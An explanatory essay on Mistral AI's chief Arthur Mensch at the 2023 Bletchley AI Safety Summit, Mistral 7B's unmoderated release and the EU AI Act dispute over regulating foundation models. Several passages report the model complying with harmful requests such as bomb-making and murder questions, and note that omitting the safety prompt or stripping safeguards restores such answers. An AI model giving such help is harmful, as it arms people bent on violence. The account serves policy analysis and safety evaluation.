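# Arthur Mensch and Mistral AI at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

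## The summit's agenda and Mistral's position in autumn 2023

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society came to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI models. The guest list included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, a Paris company that was about six months old and had released one model. A month earlier, Mensch had said publicly who should be responsible for the safety of AI systems, but the governments at Bletchley emphasised the responsibility of a different group.

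### Why Britain called the summit

On 4 September 2023, the UK government announced that the summit would focus on risks that the most powerful AI systems create or make much worse, such as the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave fuller reasons a week before the summit in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He argued that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, that competition gave them a reason to hurry, and that only governments could properly assess threats to national security. The dangers he listed included fraud, cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, and humanity losing control of AI completely.

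On that last danger, Sunak quoted a statement, signed by hundreds of AI experts earlier that year, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But he also told his audience that nobody needed to lose sleep over it for now, and that some experts think it will never happen. He did not propose a law, and said Britain would not "rush to regulate". Instead, it would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models and ask other countries to back a scientific report inspired by the work of the UN's climate panel.

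The summit's working term was "frontier AI". The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Most of these are foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that can support many different applications. Because the definition compares a model with its contemporaries, the threshold rises whenever someone releases a better one, and a model need not be dangerous to meet it. The law firm Bristows traced much of the summit's focus to a July 2023 paper by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and other organisations, which did include danger in its definition of frontier AI, as foundation models with capabilities that could "pose severe risks to public safety".

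Within this field the government focused on two risks, misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to bodies already working on them, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, but said it did not mean to play down these issues. Among the critics, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that a definition of AI safety based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system.

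The French think tank IRIS suspected commercial interest. Its *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023) argued that the largest firms preferred rules about apocalyptic risks to rules about their current products, and that a licensing system for frontier models would slow down open-source competitors. As circumstantial evidence, it cited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had supported regulation before the US Congress and a few days later threatened to leave Europe if the rules there went further. Employees of OpenAI and DeepMind helped define "frontier AI", which lends the suspicion some weight, though people can sincerely worry about a danger that it also suits their employer to stress.

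### The declaration and the roundtables

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. Its text is less apocalyptic than the advance criticism suggested. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) begins with AI already in use in housing, employment and justice, then covers fairness, bias, privacy and transparency, and calls all these issues "critically important". It then turns to frontier AI, where the signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it contains nothing about open models. It states that those who develop frontier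 AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing and evaluation.

The first day's discussions took place in eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what companies, governments and scientists should do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries. The summaries name no speakers apart from the chairs, so no opinion in them can safely be attributed to Mensch.

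Participants in the roundtable on misuse, led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to mount cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. They expected the risk to grow as models became more capable and easier to obtain, and they thought company safeguards would not be enough without government action.

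Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable advances. Participants expected rising investment to keep producing abilities that a model's makers had neither predicted nor intended, and they wanted rigorous testing in secure conditions. The session also produced the day's fullest statement on open models. The group saw benefits in open access for transparency and research, but noted that nobody can withdraw a model with dangerous capabilities after its release. They thought this merited "particular concern" and an open discussion to balance risks and benefits.

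Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the third roundtable, on loss of control. The group regarded current systems as relatively easy to control, since they need human prompting and generally fail at planning over time. "Current models do not present an existential risk", according to the summary, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human oversight. But the evidence was too thin to rule out an existential risk from future models. Given this uncertainty, the group raised the option of tighter restrictions on some frontier development and potentially even a pause.

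At the fourth roundtable, on society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, participants used "existential" in a different sense. They concluded that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They recommended applying existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property, and evaluating models in the settings where people use them.

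Open models got little space elsewhere. They were on the agenda of the sixth roundtable, on national policy, but do not appear in its summary. Participants in the seventh said that open-source models "can quickly spread" between countries. The scientists in the eighth wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly", and thought model size was relevant. On the second day, governments and companies also agreed a plan for safety testing. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) afterwards reported a debate in which open-source models were described both as a particular safety risk and as a source of innovation and transparency. None of these documents recommends restricting open release as such.

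Catastrophic risks therefore featured more prominently in the programme than in the discussions. Three of the four risk sessions dealt with misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control, which the chair's summary described as "particularly pressing". The same summary reported that participants on both days wanted present harms tackled with equal urgency. The critics were right about the organisers' priorities, but less so if they expected no participants to object.

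### Mensch and the founding of Mistral

Mensch came to this debate as a researcher on large models. He had studied at the École Polytechnique and spent nearly three years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he was one of four equal lead contributors to the paper usually called Chinchilla, after its model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. With computation fixed, a bigger model must therefore be trained on less text. Earlier work had recommended using ten times the computation to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. After training more than 400 models,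 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, or a little over three times each for a tenfold increase in computation. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tasks and took less computation to run.

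Mensch wanted to compete with Google from a small office. He set up Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two former Meta researchers (Fortune, 2025). Four weeks after launching, with no product, they raised €105 million. Smith and Lewin (2023), in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, published the document that had persuaded the investors, who included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

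Mistral AI's *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* (2024), a later copy of that 2023 pitch, is a good guide to what the founders wanted before they had critics to answer. They described an emerging oligopoly of American companies and called Europe's lack of a serious contender a major geopolitical issue. They planned to release some models openly and keep "the strongest and most specialised models" for negotiated access. They expected most of the value in the new market to lie in the models themselves, not in the products others built on them. Safety was to be one of the company's "North stars". It would release models in stages and have a red team, a group of testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, find problems first, so that "our models can only be used for purposes aligned with our values".

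That last promise is very hard to reconcile with open weights, which means publishing a model's learned parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Once a company has published the parameters, it no longer controls how people use them.

### Mistral 7B and its critics

Mistral released its first model on 27 September 2023. The announcement, *Mistral 7B* (Mistral AI, 2023), reported that the 7.3-billion-parameter model outperformed Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark the company had run. Mistral offered the model under the Apache 2.0 licence for use "without restrictions". *The economics of trading equity for compute are not great* (Smith, 2023) estimated its computing cost at $400,000 to $450,000, against more than $100 million for GPT-4. Mensch told Smith that "the foundational layer story isn't written yet" in reply to doubts that startups could compete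 with the largest firms in training big models.

The same day, Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) argued that application makers should choose their own guardrails instead of inheriting a supplier's biases, and that public institutions could audit open models for flaws. It also listed the smallest models to score above 60 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge: Gopher with 280 billion parameters in 2021, Chinchilla with 70 billion in 2022, Llama 2 with 34 billion in July 2023, and now Mistral 7B. Mistral presented this trend as a success, but a participant in Yi Zeng's roundtable might have found it concerning, because it implies that a capability limited to leading laboratories one year may be free to download two years later.

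Within days, the AI safety researcher Paul Röttger compiled 178 questions with the model's answers, and journalists ran their own tests. According to 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the model explained how to kill one's wife, where to get the materials for crack cocaine and what the benefits of ethnic cleansing were. Mistral had distributed it as a torrent, a file that users pass directly to one another, so it was practically impossible to recall. 404 Media conceded that such information was already online, but noted that a Google search for ways to kill one's wife led first to a domestic violence hotline.

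Röttger's main complaint to 404 Media was that Mistral had not mentioned safety in its public statements. If the company meant to release an unmoderated model, he argued, it should have said so "from the get go". Mistral added the sentence about the model having no "moderation mechanism" to its announcement only after he had published examples of the model's answers.

### "Almost as a programming language"

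Mensch replied at the Sifted Summit, a technology conference. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported his remarks on 4 October. In the headline, "developers" means people who build products on a model, and "builders" means companies like Mistral. To illustrate the criticism, Sifted reported that Mistral 7B gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard all refused to provide.

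"It was not a mistake," Mensch said. He thought the best route to safety was to make a model that can answer any prompt and then instruct it on what it may answer. Mistral's models were "to be seen as middleware, as a tool — almost as a programming language", and "a programming language can be used to make malware and software", so he concluded that "responsibility for the safe distribution of AI systems lies with the application maker". But he accepted that model developers should supply tools for putting guardrails on their models and making them safe. He also said that many European customers would not want to rely on American providers, which gave Mistral "a geographical stake" that it was willing to exploit.

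The comparison has some merit. A children's tutor and a tool for police analysts need different limits, and whoever builds each product knows more about its users than Mistral does. Refusals built in by a model's developer can also block harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt flatly refused 38 per cent of 250 harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of coke.

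But a chat model supplies expertise, such as how to make a bomb, while someone who writes malware in a programming language must already have the expertise. The comparison also assumes that an application maker stands between the model and the public, yet anyone who downloaded the chat version of Mistral 7B could question it directly. The phrase "not a mistake" addresses the charge of careless design but not Röttger's complaint about disclosure.

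The promised tools soon followed. On 10 October, *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023), which Mensch co-wrote, presented a system prompt, a short standing instruction that an application places before the user's question. It told the model to assist "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful content. The paper reported that with this prompt the model declined all 175 unsafe requests it was given, but was slightly less useful in general.

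Outside testers got less favourable results. Röttger and colleagues asked the model 200 unsafe questions, and it complied fully with 64 per cent of them without the guardrail prompt. With the prompt, it still complied with seven, including some about theft and fraud, and refused almost a tenth of the harmless questions. In *SimpleSafetyTests*, Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) used 100 blunter requests and judged 49 per cent of the answers unsafe without the prompt (46 per cent elsewhere in the paper) and 10 per cent with it. Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers even without such a prompt, and GPT-4 gave one. Mensch's division of labour thus worked tolerably well for companies that wanted a safe product and would add their own filters, but it did nothing to stop a user from leaving out the prompt to get bomb instructions.

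None of this makes Mistral 7B a catastrophic risk. It was also not frontier AI by the summit's definition, so the declaration's "particularly strong responsibility" did not clearly apply to it. But Mensch's rule, as Sifted reported it, had no exception for stronger models, and Mistral had described the 7B as "only a first step toward building the frontier models on our roadmap".

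## Mistral at Bletchley Park, 1 and 2 November 2023

Mensch was at Bletchley Park on 2 November, the second day of the summit. BTA's *Britain AI Scrutiny* includes an Associated Press photograph of him there that day. He is also in the group photograph of leaders and executives, on the top riser, second from the left, according to Innovators Under 35's *Arthur Mensch* (2024). It is unclear whether he came on the first day, because the UK government's list of attendees names organisations and not people.

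The English and French press coverage does not quote anything Mensch said at the summit. According to the news site UKTN, the organisers held most of the talks behind closed doors and kept journalists in a separate building, with only a handful of brief interviews. Some executives did speak in public. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the startup Inflection AI, told a press conference that he saw no evidence of "significant catastrophic harms" from models the size of GPT-4, but that the industry might have to consider a pause within about five years (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*). The UK government's summaries of the roundtables on both days name only the chairs.

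Mensch signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a public letter published on 31 October, the day before the summit opened, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* He is seventh on a list that has since grown to 1,821 names, so he was probably among the first to sign. The signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse open models and that "ill-equipped developers" can deploy them. But they argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could prevent harm to society at large. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power.

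The letter is weak evidence of Mensch's own opinions. Its signatories, who included campaigners, academics and a French minister, said they disagreed about how companies should release open models. The letter also concedes that some of the people who deploy models are ill-equipped to do so, which makes it harder to argue, as Mensch had four weeks earlier, that they should be responsible for safe distribution.

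### The safety testing statement

Mistral's name appears in one document from 2 November, the summit's second day, when representatives of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies met to discuss testing the next generation of AI models. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral was the only one based in the European Union. The document's list of countries does not include China, which had backed the declaration the day before.

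The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", Britain's own account of what the participants had accepted. It has no signatures, deadlines or penalties. The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and "acknowledged" several responsibilities. The governments "plan" to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances".

The UK government described the result in stronger terms. In a press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, it said that countries and companies "have agreed a ground-breaking plan", and Sunak called it a "historic agreement". Some coverage went further. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* reported that Mistral and eight other companies had "agreed to the arrangements", under which government agencies would test their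 models, and called the governments "signatories".

Sunak also announced that the companies would give governments early access to their models, but the word "access" does not occur in the statement. As Perrigo noted, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain early or priority access in June, and Sunak did not explain what was new. He also did not say whether governments would receive a model's weights or only be able to send it questions. This mattered less for Mistral 7B, because any government could download its weights. Mistral could still offer governments access to a model before its release, but the statement did not require it to.

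Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, made a similar point in the British press release, saying that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". So although Mistral took part in the session and there is no report that it objected, it is too strong to say that the company agreed to government testing.

It is also unclear which government would have tested Mistral's models. The statement makes each government responsible for ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in its own country, so Mistral's models fell to France. In the press release, the French government promised to contribute through existing bodies, namely the EU's AI testing facilities and a French programme called Confiance.ai. It did not announce a new institute.

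Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had promised a week earlier, grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI that was about four months old. Its first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. According to Pinsent Masons, the institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for decisions about release, and the government admitted that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a model's abilities. A company whose model did badly in a test could therefore still release it, unless another law prevented it.

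### How the statement compares with Mensch's October position

In October, Mensch had said that application makers were responsible for safe distribution and model developers for supplying the safety tools. This is partly consistent with the statement of 2 November. Participants called safety "a shared responsibility across the AI life cycle" and included deployers and users in it. They also made model developers responsible for "the technical means of mitigating risks", which fairly describes the guardrail prompt Mistral had published on 10 October.

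The statement conflicts with Mensch's position on testing. It gives developers the "responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing", whatever their customers do later. Mensch had compared a model to a programming language, and nobody expects a language's designers to test it for dangerous abilities before release. The participants at Bletchley thought a model may have such abilities of its own and should be tested for them before anyone builds a product on it. Both views can be partly right, since many harms do depend on the product. But whether a model can help someone design a weapon depends on the model, and its developer is better placed to find out than a small company that has just downloaded it.

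Participants wanted models evaluated before and after deployment. The timing matters more for Mistral than for most of the other companies at the summit because Mistral releases open models, which nobody can withdraw, as the UK government noted in its summary of the first day. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it if a test after release goes badly. For an open model, tests after release can warn people and improve the next version, but only tests before release can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation.

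Transparency is less clear-cut. Sifted reported in October that Mistral expected openness to win trust, because application makers could fully access a model and change it. Open weights let outsiders examine and modify a model, whereas OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 private. But the weights do not show what tests the company ran or what it found. Mistral had done poorly on that kind of transparency with its first model, as Röttger had complained.

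Mensch's reported remarks in October neither supported nor opposed government evaluation of models. He could have accepted it for the strongest models and kept his rule for everything else. The statement allowed this, because most of its duties concern frontier AI. It required nothing new of Mistral 7B, but it would have begun to matter with the frontier models that Mistral said it was planning. In their pitch to investors that summer, the founders had promised a red team that would look for problems before release, so the statement is closer to that pitch than to what Mensch said on stage in October.

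### The companies' safety policies

Before the summit, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to seven, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the ten companies in the testing session, only Mistral and xAI had no policy linked there, if Google DeepMind's counts for Google as well.

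The government had not asked Mistral for a safety policy, so Mistral had not refused to provide one. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the same seven companies as the ones the government asked. The UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, dates the request to September. Mistral released its first model only at the end of that month, so it had little or no record for a minister to ask about.

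Mistral would have found some of the nine areas difficult. The government wanted companies to describe how they secured their model weights, and how they prevented and monitored misuse after deployment. A company that publishes its weights gives up most of its ability to do either. Meta, which also released models openly, was among the seven, so open release did not exempt a company from the exercise. Other areas, such as evaluations, red teaming and checks on training data, would have suited Mistral well enough. The most demanding area, "responsible capability scaling", was meant only for frontier AI. Under it, companies would have set out in advance which dangerous abilities would make them slow down or pause.

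Mistral's absence from the October list is therefore easy to excuse, though it became harder to do so as the company grew. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, surveys policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The December 2025 version lists twelve companies that have published one, and Mistral is still not among them.

### Who was invited

In early October, Matt Clifford, one of the summit's chief organisers, explained that places were limited. Many startups and investors wanted to attend, but of these only companies "building the most powerful models" would get in. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), Clifford said the aim was to ensure proper scrutiny of companies whose systems might be dangerous, not to "pull up the drawbridge".

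Smaller companies were unhappy with this. In The Next Web's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK's AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023), Victor Botev of Iris.ai, a startup in Oslo, argued that small firms and open-source developers often come up with new ideas, but nobody listens to them about regulation. Ekaterina Almasque of the venture capital firm OpenOcean complained of the "shutting out of many in the AI startup community". Hector Zenil, who had founded a healthcare startup, feared that companies with commercial interests in one kind of AI would dominate the event.

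The official list supports only part of this complaint. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry organisations, half of them American. Thirty-four were technology companies, including 16 startups or scaleups, though these were mostly older and larger ones. The list also includes open-source developers besides Mistral and Meta, such as Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Stability AI and the Mozilla Foundation.

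Mistral's invitation shows that a very young company could get in, though this one trained foundation models and had the money to do so. Mistral hardly met Clifford's criterion, since its only model was far less powerful than GPT-4. The organisers may have considered its plans and funding, or may have wanted a French company, but they gave no reason. Botev and Zenil were speaking for a much larger group of firms, many of which build products for a particular use. Mensch wanted to make these application makers responsible for safety, but few small ones attended.

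The selection was narrower still in the testing session, where Meta and Mistral were the only two of the ten companies known mainly for open models. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Perrigo that the summit had not left enough space to find more agreement about open source. Many people in the discussions Whittlestone attended wanted something subtler than a choice between open and closed, but they disagreed on what.

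Groups outside industry had a broader objection. In an open letter announced in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), more than 100 civil society organisations told Sunak that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, told Perrigo that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". For these critics, including another model developer such as Mistral did not make the summit more representative.

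### Kak and Le Maire on concentrated power

On the second day, Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the large companies in a speech to government leaders and AI executives. The speech was published as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023). Kak argued that a few companies had accumulated data, computing power, talent and capital through a business built on surveillance, while regulators were slow to act. The belief that larger models are always more capable now strengthens those companies further, because it raises demand for resources that few firms control. Nvidia has a near monopoly on the chips, Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, and the largest technology firms own the best data. Kak thought this concentration was bad for innovation, national security and financial stability, but above all for democracy.

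Mensch agreed with much of Kak's diagnosis. Mistral's pitch to investors had described an emerging American oligopoly, and he and Kak both signed the Mozilla letter. But Mensch's remedy was a strong European competitor, while Kak wanted laws with enforceable consequences and future summits that would "contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power". Kak argued that companies should not release AI systems widely until they have shown that they have dealt with the risks. Such a rule would have applied to Mistral 7B, which fell outside the summit's focus on frontier AI.

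Kak's account also raises a problem for Mensch's remedy, because a new model developer still needs Nvidia's chips and usually a cloud provider. Better methods lower the cost but don't remove the need for computation. Even Mensch's work on Chinchilla was about how best to use a given amount of it. Competition among model developers could therefore increase while their suppliers grow stronger. That competition would still benefit application makers by giving them more choice, but it would not answer Kak's objection.

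The French government's position was closer to Mensch's. Bruno Le Maire, the finance minister, told reporters at Bletchley that innovation had to come before regulation, and that he wanted conditions in which a "European OpenAI" could emerge. Mistral was an obvious candidate, though the reports don't mention him naming it. In the same remarks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister*, he warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few private companies in a few countries. Bloomberg Law's *France's Le Maire Says Nvidia's AI Dominance Stifles Competition* (2023) quotes him as saying that a single country with all the technology and all the companies "would be a failure for all of us". Le Maire was partly worried about which countries own the technology, and a French champion would ease that worry. It might not ease Kak's concern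 about private power as such, since it could become another of the powerful companies.

Le Maire described the summit as a way to put the "first pillars" of regulation in place, and France was one of the countries in the testing session. He admitted that nobody really knew what the long-term risks might be. CSActu reported that he wanted governments to concentrate on short-term risks until France hosted the next full summit. He counted disinformation, the effect on jobs and the concentration of the technology in a handful of private companies among those risks.

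## Mensch's case against regulating models, November 2023 to March 2024

The safety testing statement was voluntary, but the European Union was negotiating a law that could bind Mistral. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, with strict duties for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, while the text was still being negotiated, the European Parliament wanted duties for foundation models too, regardless of how people used them. Mensch argued against this in a written statement two weeks after the summit and in interviews over the following months.

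### The dispute over foundation models

On 24 October, a week before the summit, the Parliament, the member states and the Commission seemed close to a compromise. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, the Parliament gave up its plan to regulate every foundation model. Stricter duties would apply only to the most powerful ones, which came mostly from companies outside Europe. Jascha Bareis, on Verfassungsblog (2023), wrote that these duties included red-teaming before release and external audits afterwards. This resembled the testing the Bletchley session endorsed.

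The compromise fell apart on 10 November. France and Germany wanted the rules for foundation models withdrawn, arguing that they would hurt European companies like Mistral. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser on the Parliament's side, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room he would have given the law at most a 10 per cent chance.

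Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on 18 November. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the law. Euractiv (2023) called the proposal "mandatory self-regulation", with no sanctions at first. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would then have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

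### Mensch's argument

Mensch published his statement on 16 November, between the breakdown and the joint paper. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted the same day, he described foundation models as the engine behind some AI applications and wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He argued that the law bans malware but does not regulate the programming language C just because people can write malware in it. He thought language models offered a more abstract way to program a computer than C does, and that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

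He was now using the comparison to say what the law should cover, having used it six weeks earlier to explain why Mistral 7B answered dangerous questions.

He went further on a podcast that the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published on 11 December. According to VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on*, the firm was also among the investors in a $415 million funding round that month, which valued Mistral, with its 22 staff, at about $2 billion. In the extract that a16z later published in *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024), Mensch said there was "no point in regulating something that is neutral in itself". A longer extract, in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast AI + a16z*, includes his reason for regulating applications instead: "you never use a large language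 model itself". He also repeated that model developers would supply safety tools, including ones to measure whether an application was safe.

Mensch completed his argument in an interview on another podcast, Unsupervised Learning, published on 28 March 2024 as *CEO and Co-Founder of Mistral Arthur Mensch on the Next Frontiers*. According to a machine-generated summary on TubeGraph, he wanted regulators to press application makers to show that their products work safely. Application makers would then demand models they could control and check, which would put "second-order" pressure on model developers.

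Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A foundation model is a general tool, and is neutral between good and bad uses.
2. People use it only through an application.
3. Harm therefore arises in use, and nobody can certify that a model is safe without knowing its use.
4. So the law should regulate products and ban harmful uses, and leave the model alone.
5. Model developers will still have to care about safety, because application makers who must meet safety rules will choose the models that help them do so.

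This is an argument for a particular kind of regulation, and Mensch could fairly say that the AI Act began as that kind. The argument also keeps the main strength of his October position, that different products need different limits.

### Is a model like an engine or a programming language?

The engine is an awkward example, because the EU regulates some engines separately from the machines they go into. A 2016 regulation requires manufacturers to get emissions approval for bulldozer and chainsaw engines before selling them. The law can do this because some of an engine's properties, such as how much soot it emits, hardly depend on who buys it. So the question is whether a model also has dangerous properties of its own.

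In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, responded to a similar comparison, between AI and a hammer, by arguing that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens. The institute also pointed out that companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models and treat them as products. This is a good reply to Mensch's second premise, because even a law limited to product safety has a reason to cover a model that a company sells directly to customers.

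Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported during the summit that many people in the American industry were also making the neutral-tool argument, in their case against President Biden's new executive order on AI. They argued that governments should punish misuse and strengthen defences instead of restricting the tool. That approach works for hammers, because one person with a hammer can do only limited damage and the police can usually respond afterwards, but it works less well for biological weapons.

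### Pressure from customers

The fifth premise matters most in practice, because it is Mensch's answer to anyone who fears that model developers would escape responsibility. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written before the dispute, offers it some independent support. It noted that it may be hard to build a compliant high-risk system on a general system that does not comply. A customer might then pay extra for a contract that requires compliance, and both companies could benefit if the model developer can fix the problem more cheaply than the customer can. But the paper also noted that if changing the application is easier, the developer may not need to change the model at all.

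Customers can only press for a repair if they can identify the fault. If a company builds a recruitment tool that ranks women lower than equally qualified men, it can measure the bias and perhaps filter some of the results, but the cause may be in training data it has never seen. The Future of Life Institute argued that such flaws would be impossible to trace and repair if the law left the job to application makers. "Impossible" is too strong for open models. Mistral's approach has a real advantage here, because a company can retrain Mistral's weights for its own purposes in a way it cannot with GPT-4. But the weights do not reveal the training data, and according to TubeGraph, Mensch wanted any rules on data transparency to protect trade secrets.

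Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, made the economic version of this objection in Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), arguing that correcting an error once in the model costs less than correcting it a thousand times in a thousand applications. In law and economics, the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply should usually have the duty to do so, and for many faults that is the model developer. The European Digital SME Alliance raised the same concern about the burden on application makers on behalf of 45,000 enterprises, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mensch often spoke for small companies against large ones, but most small AI companies build on other people's models, and his proposal would have left those companies with the legal duties.

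Market pressure also works only when customers want a safe product. A company selling an AI tutor for children does, but someone who downloads a model to write malware will choose whichever one refuses least. To deal with that person, Mensch relies on the ban on malware itself, which works only if the police can catch offenders or defenders can stop them in time.

### Open weights and biological weapons

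This is a larger problem for open models, whose developers cannot monitor misuse. Hacker noted that users can also remove a downloaded model's built-in safeguards quite easily, sometimes by accident. He accepted that open models increase competition and counteract monopoly, but thought the risks outweighed these benefits for models above a certain level of ability. He proposed banning the full open release of those models and providing access through a monitored service instead.

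Hacker suggested, as an example, a threshold of 10^23 training operations or performance like that of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. This would have applied to Mistral immediately, because its second model, Mixtral 8x7B, rivalled GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks. Mistral released Mixtral two days after the political deal on the AI Act. Companies have since released the weights of far stronger models, so a ban at that level would have prevented most of the open models that people now use. TIME's *Mistral AI* reported that Mensch opposed restrictions on sharing models freely.

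A line at a higher level is easier to defend. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* (2026), the law firm CMS described fears that within six months open models could match Mythos, a closed model able to find serious software vulnerabilities. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. So defenders have about half a year to fix the vulnerabilities a new closed model can find before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

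Biological weapons are the hardest case for Mensch's view. The No Priors podcast covered them a week after the summit, along with limits on computing power and guardrails, according to the chapter list in Conviction's *Mistral 7B and the Open Source Revolution With Arthur Mensch*. A week later, Mensch wrote that nothing in the behaviour of foundation models justified new rules, and he made no exception for biology. This was a defensible reading of the evidence at the time, since even the misuse roundtable at Bletchley had found that GPT-4 made biological attacks only "slightly easier". But because the claim was about behaviour, it could become false as models improved, whereas the comparison with C was supposed to hold for every model.

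Later research on training data also weakens the comparison. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University discussed models whose developers had left data on human pathogens out of the training text. These models did no better than chance on tasks involving viruses but kept their useful abilities. If so, a model developer can decide before release whether a model has a dangerous ability of this kind, which an application maker cannot do, and a safety prompt is a poor substitute. Leaving out the data suits open models particularly well because users have little hidden knowledge to unlock, though someone with the data and enough expertise could still train the model on it.

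### Computing thresholds and the cost to a small company

The negotiators used the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models deserved the stricter duties. Mensch called this ill-directed in the March interview, according to TubeGraph. He accepted that Mistral could manage the burden, because it already red-teamed, evaluated and documented its models, but said that none of this solved the real problem of showing that a product works safely. He said this was technically difficult because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a company has to keep checking its product.

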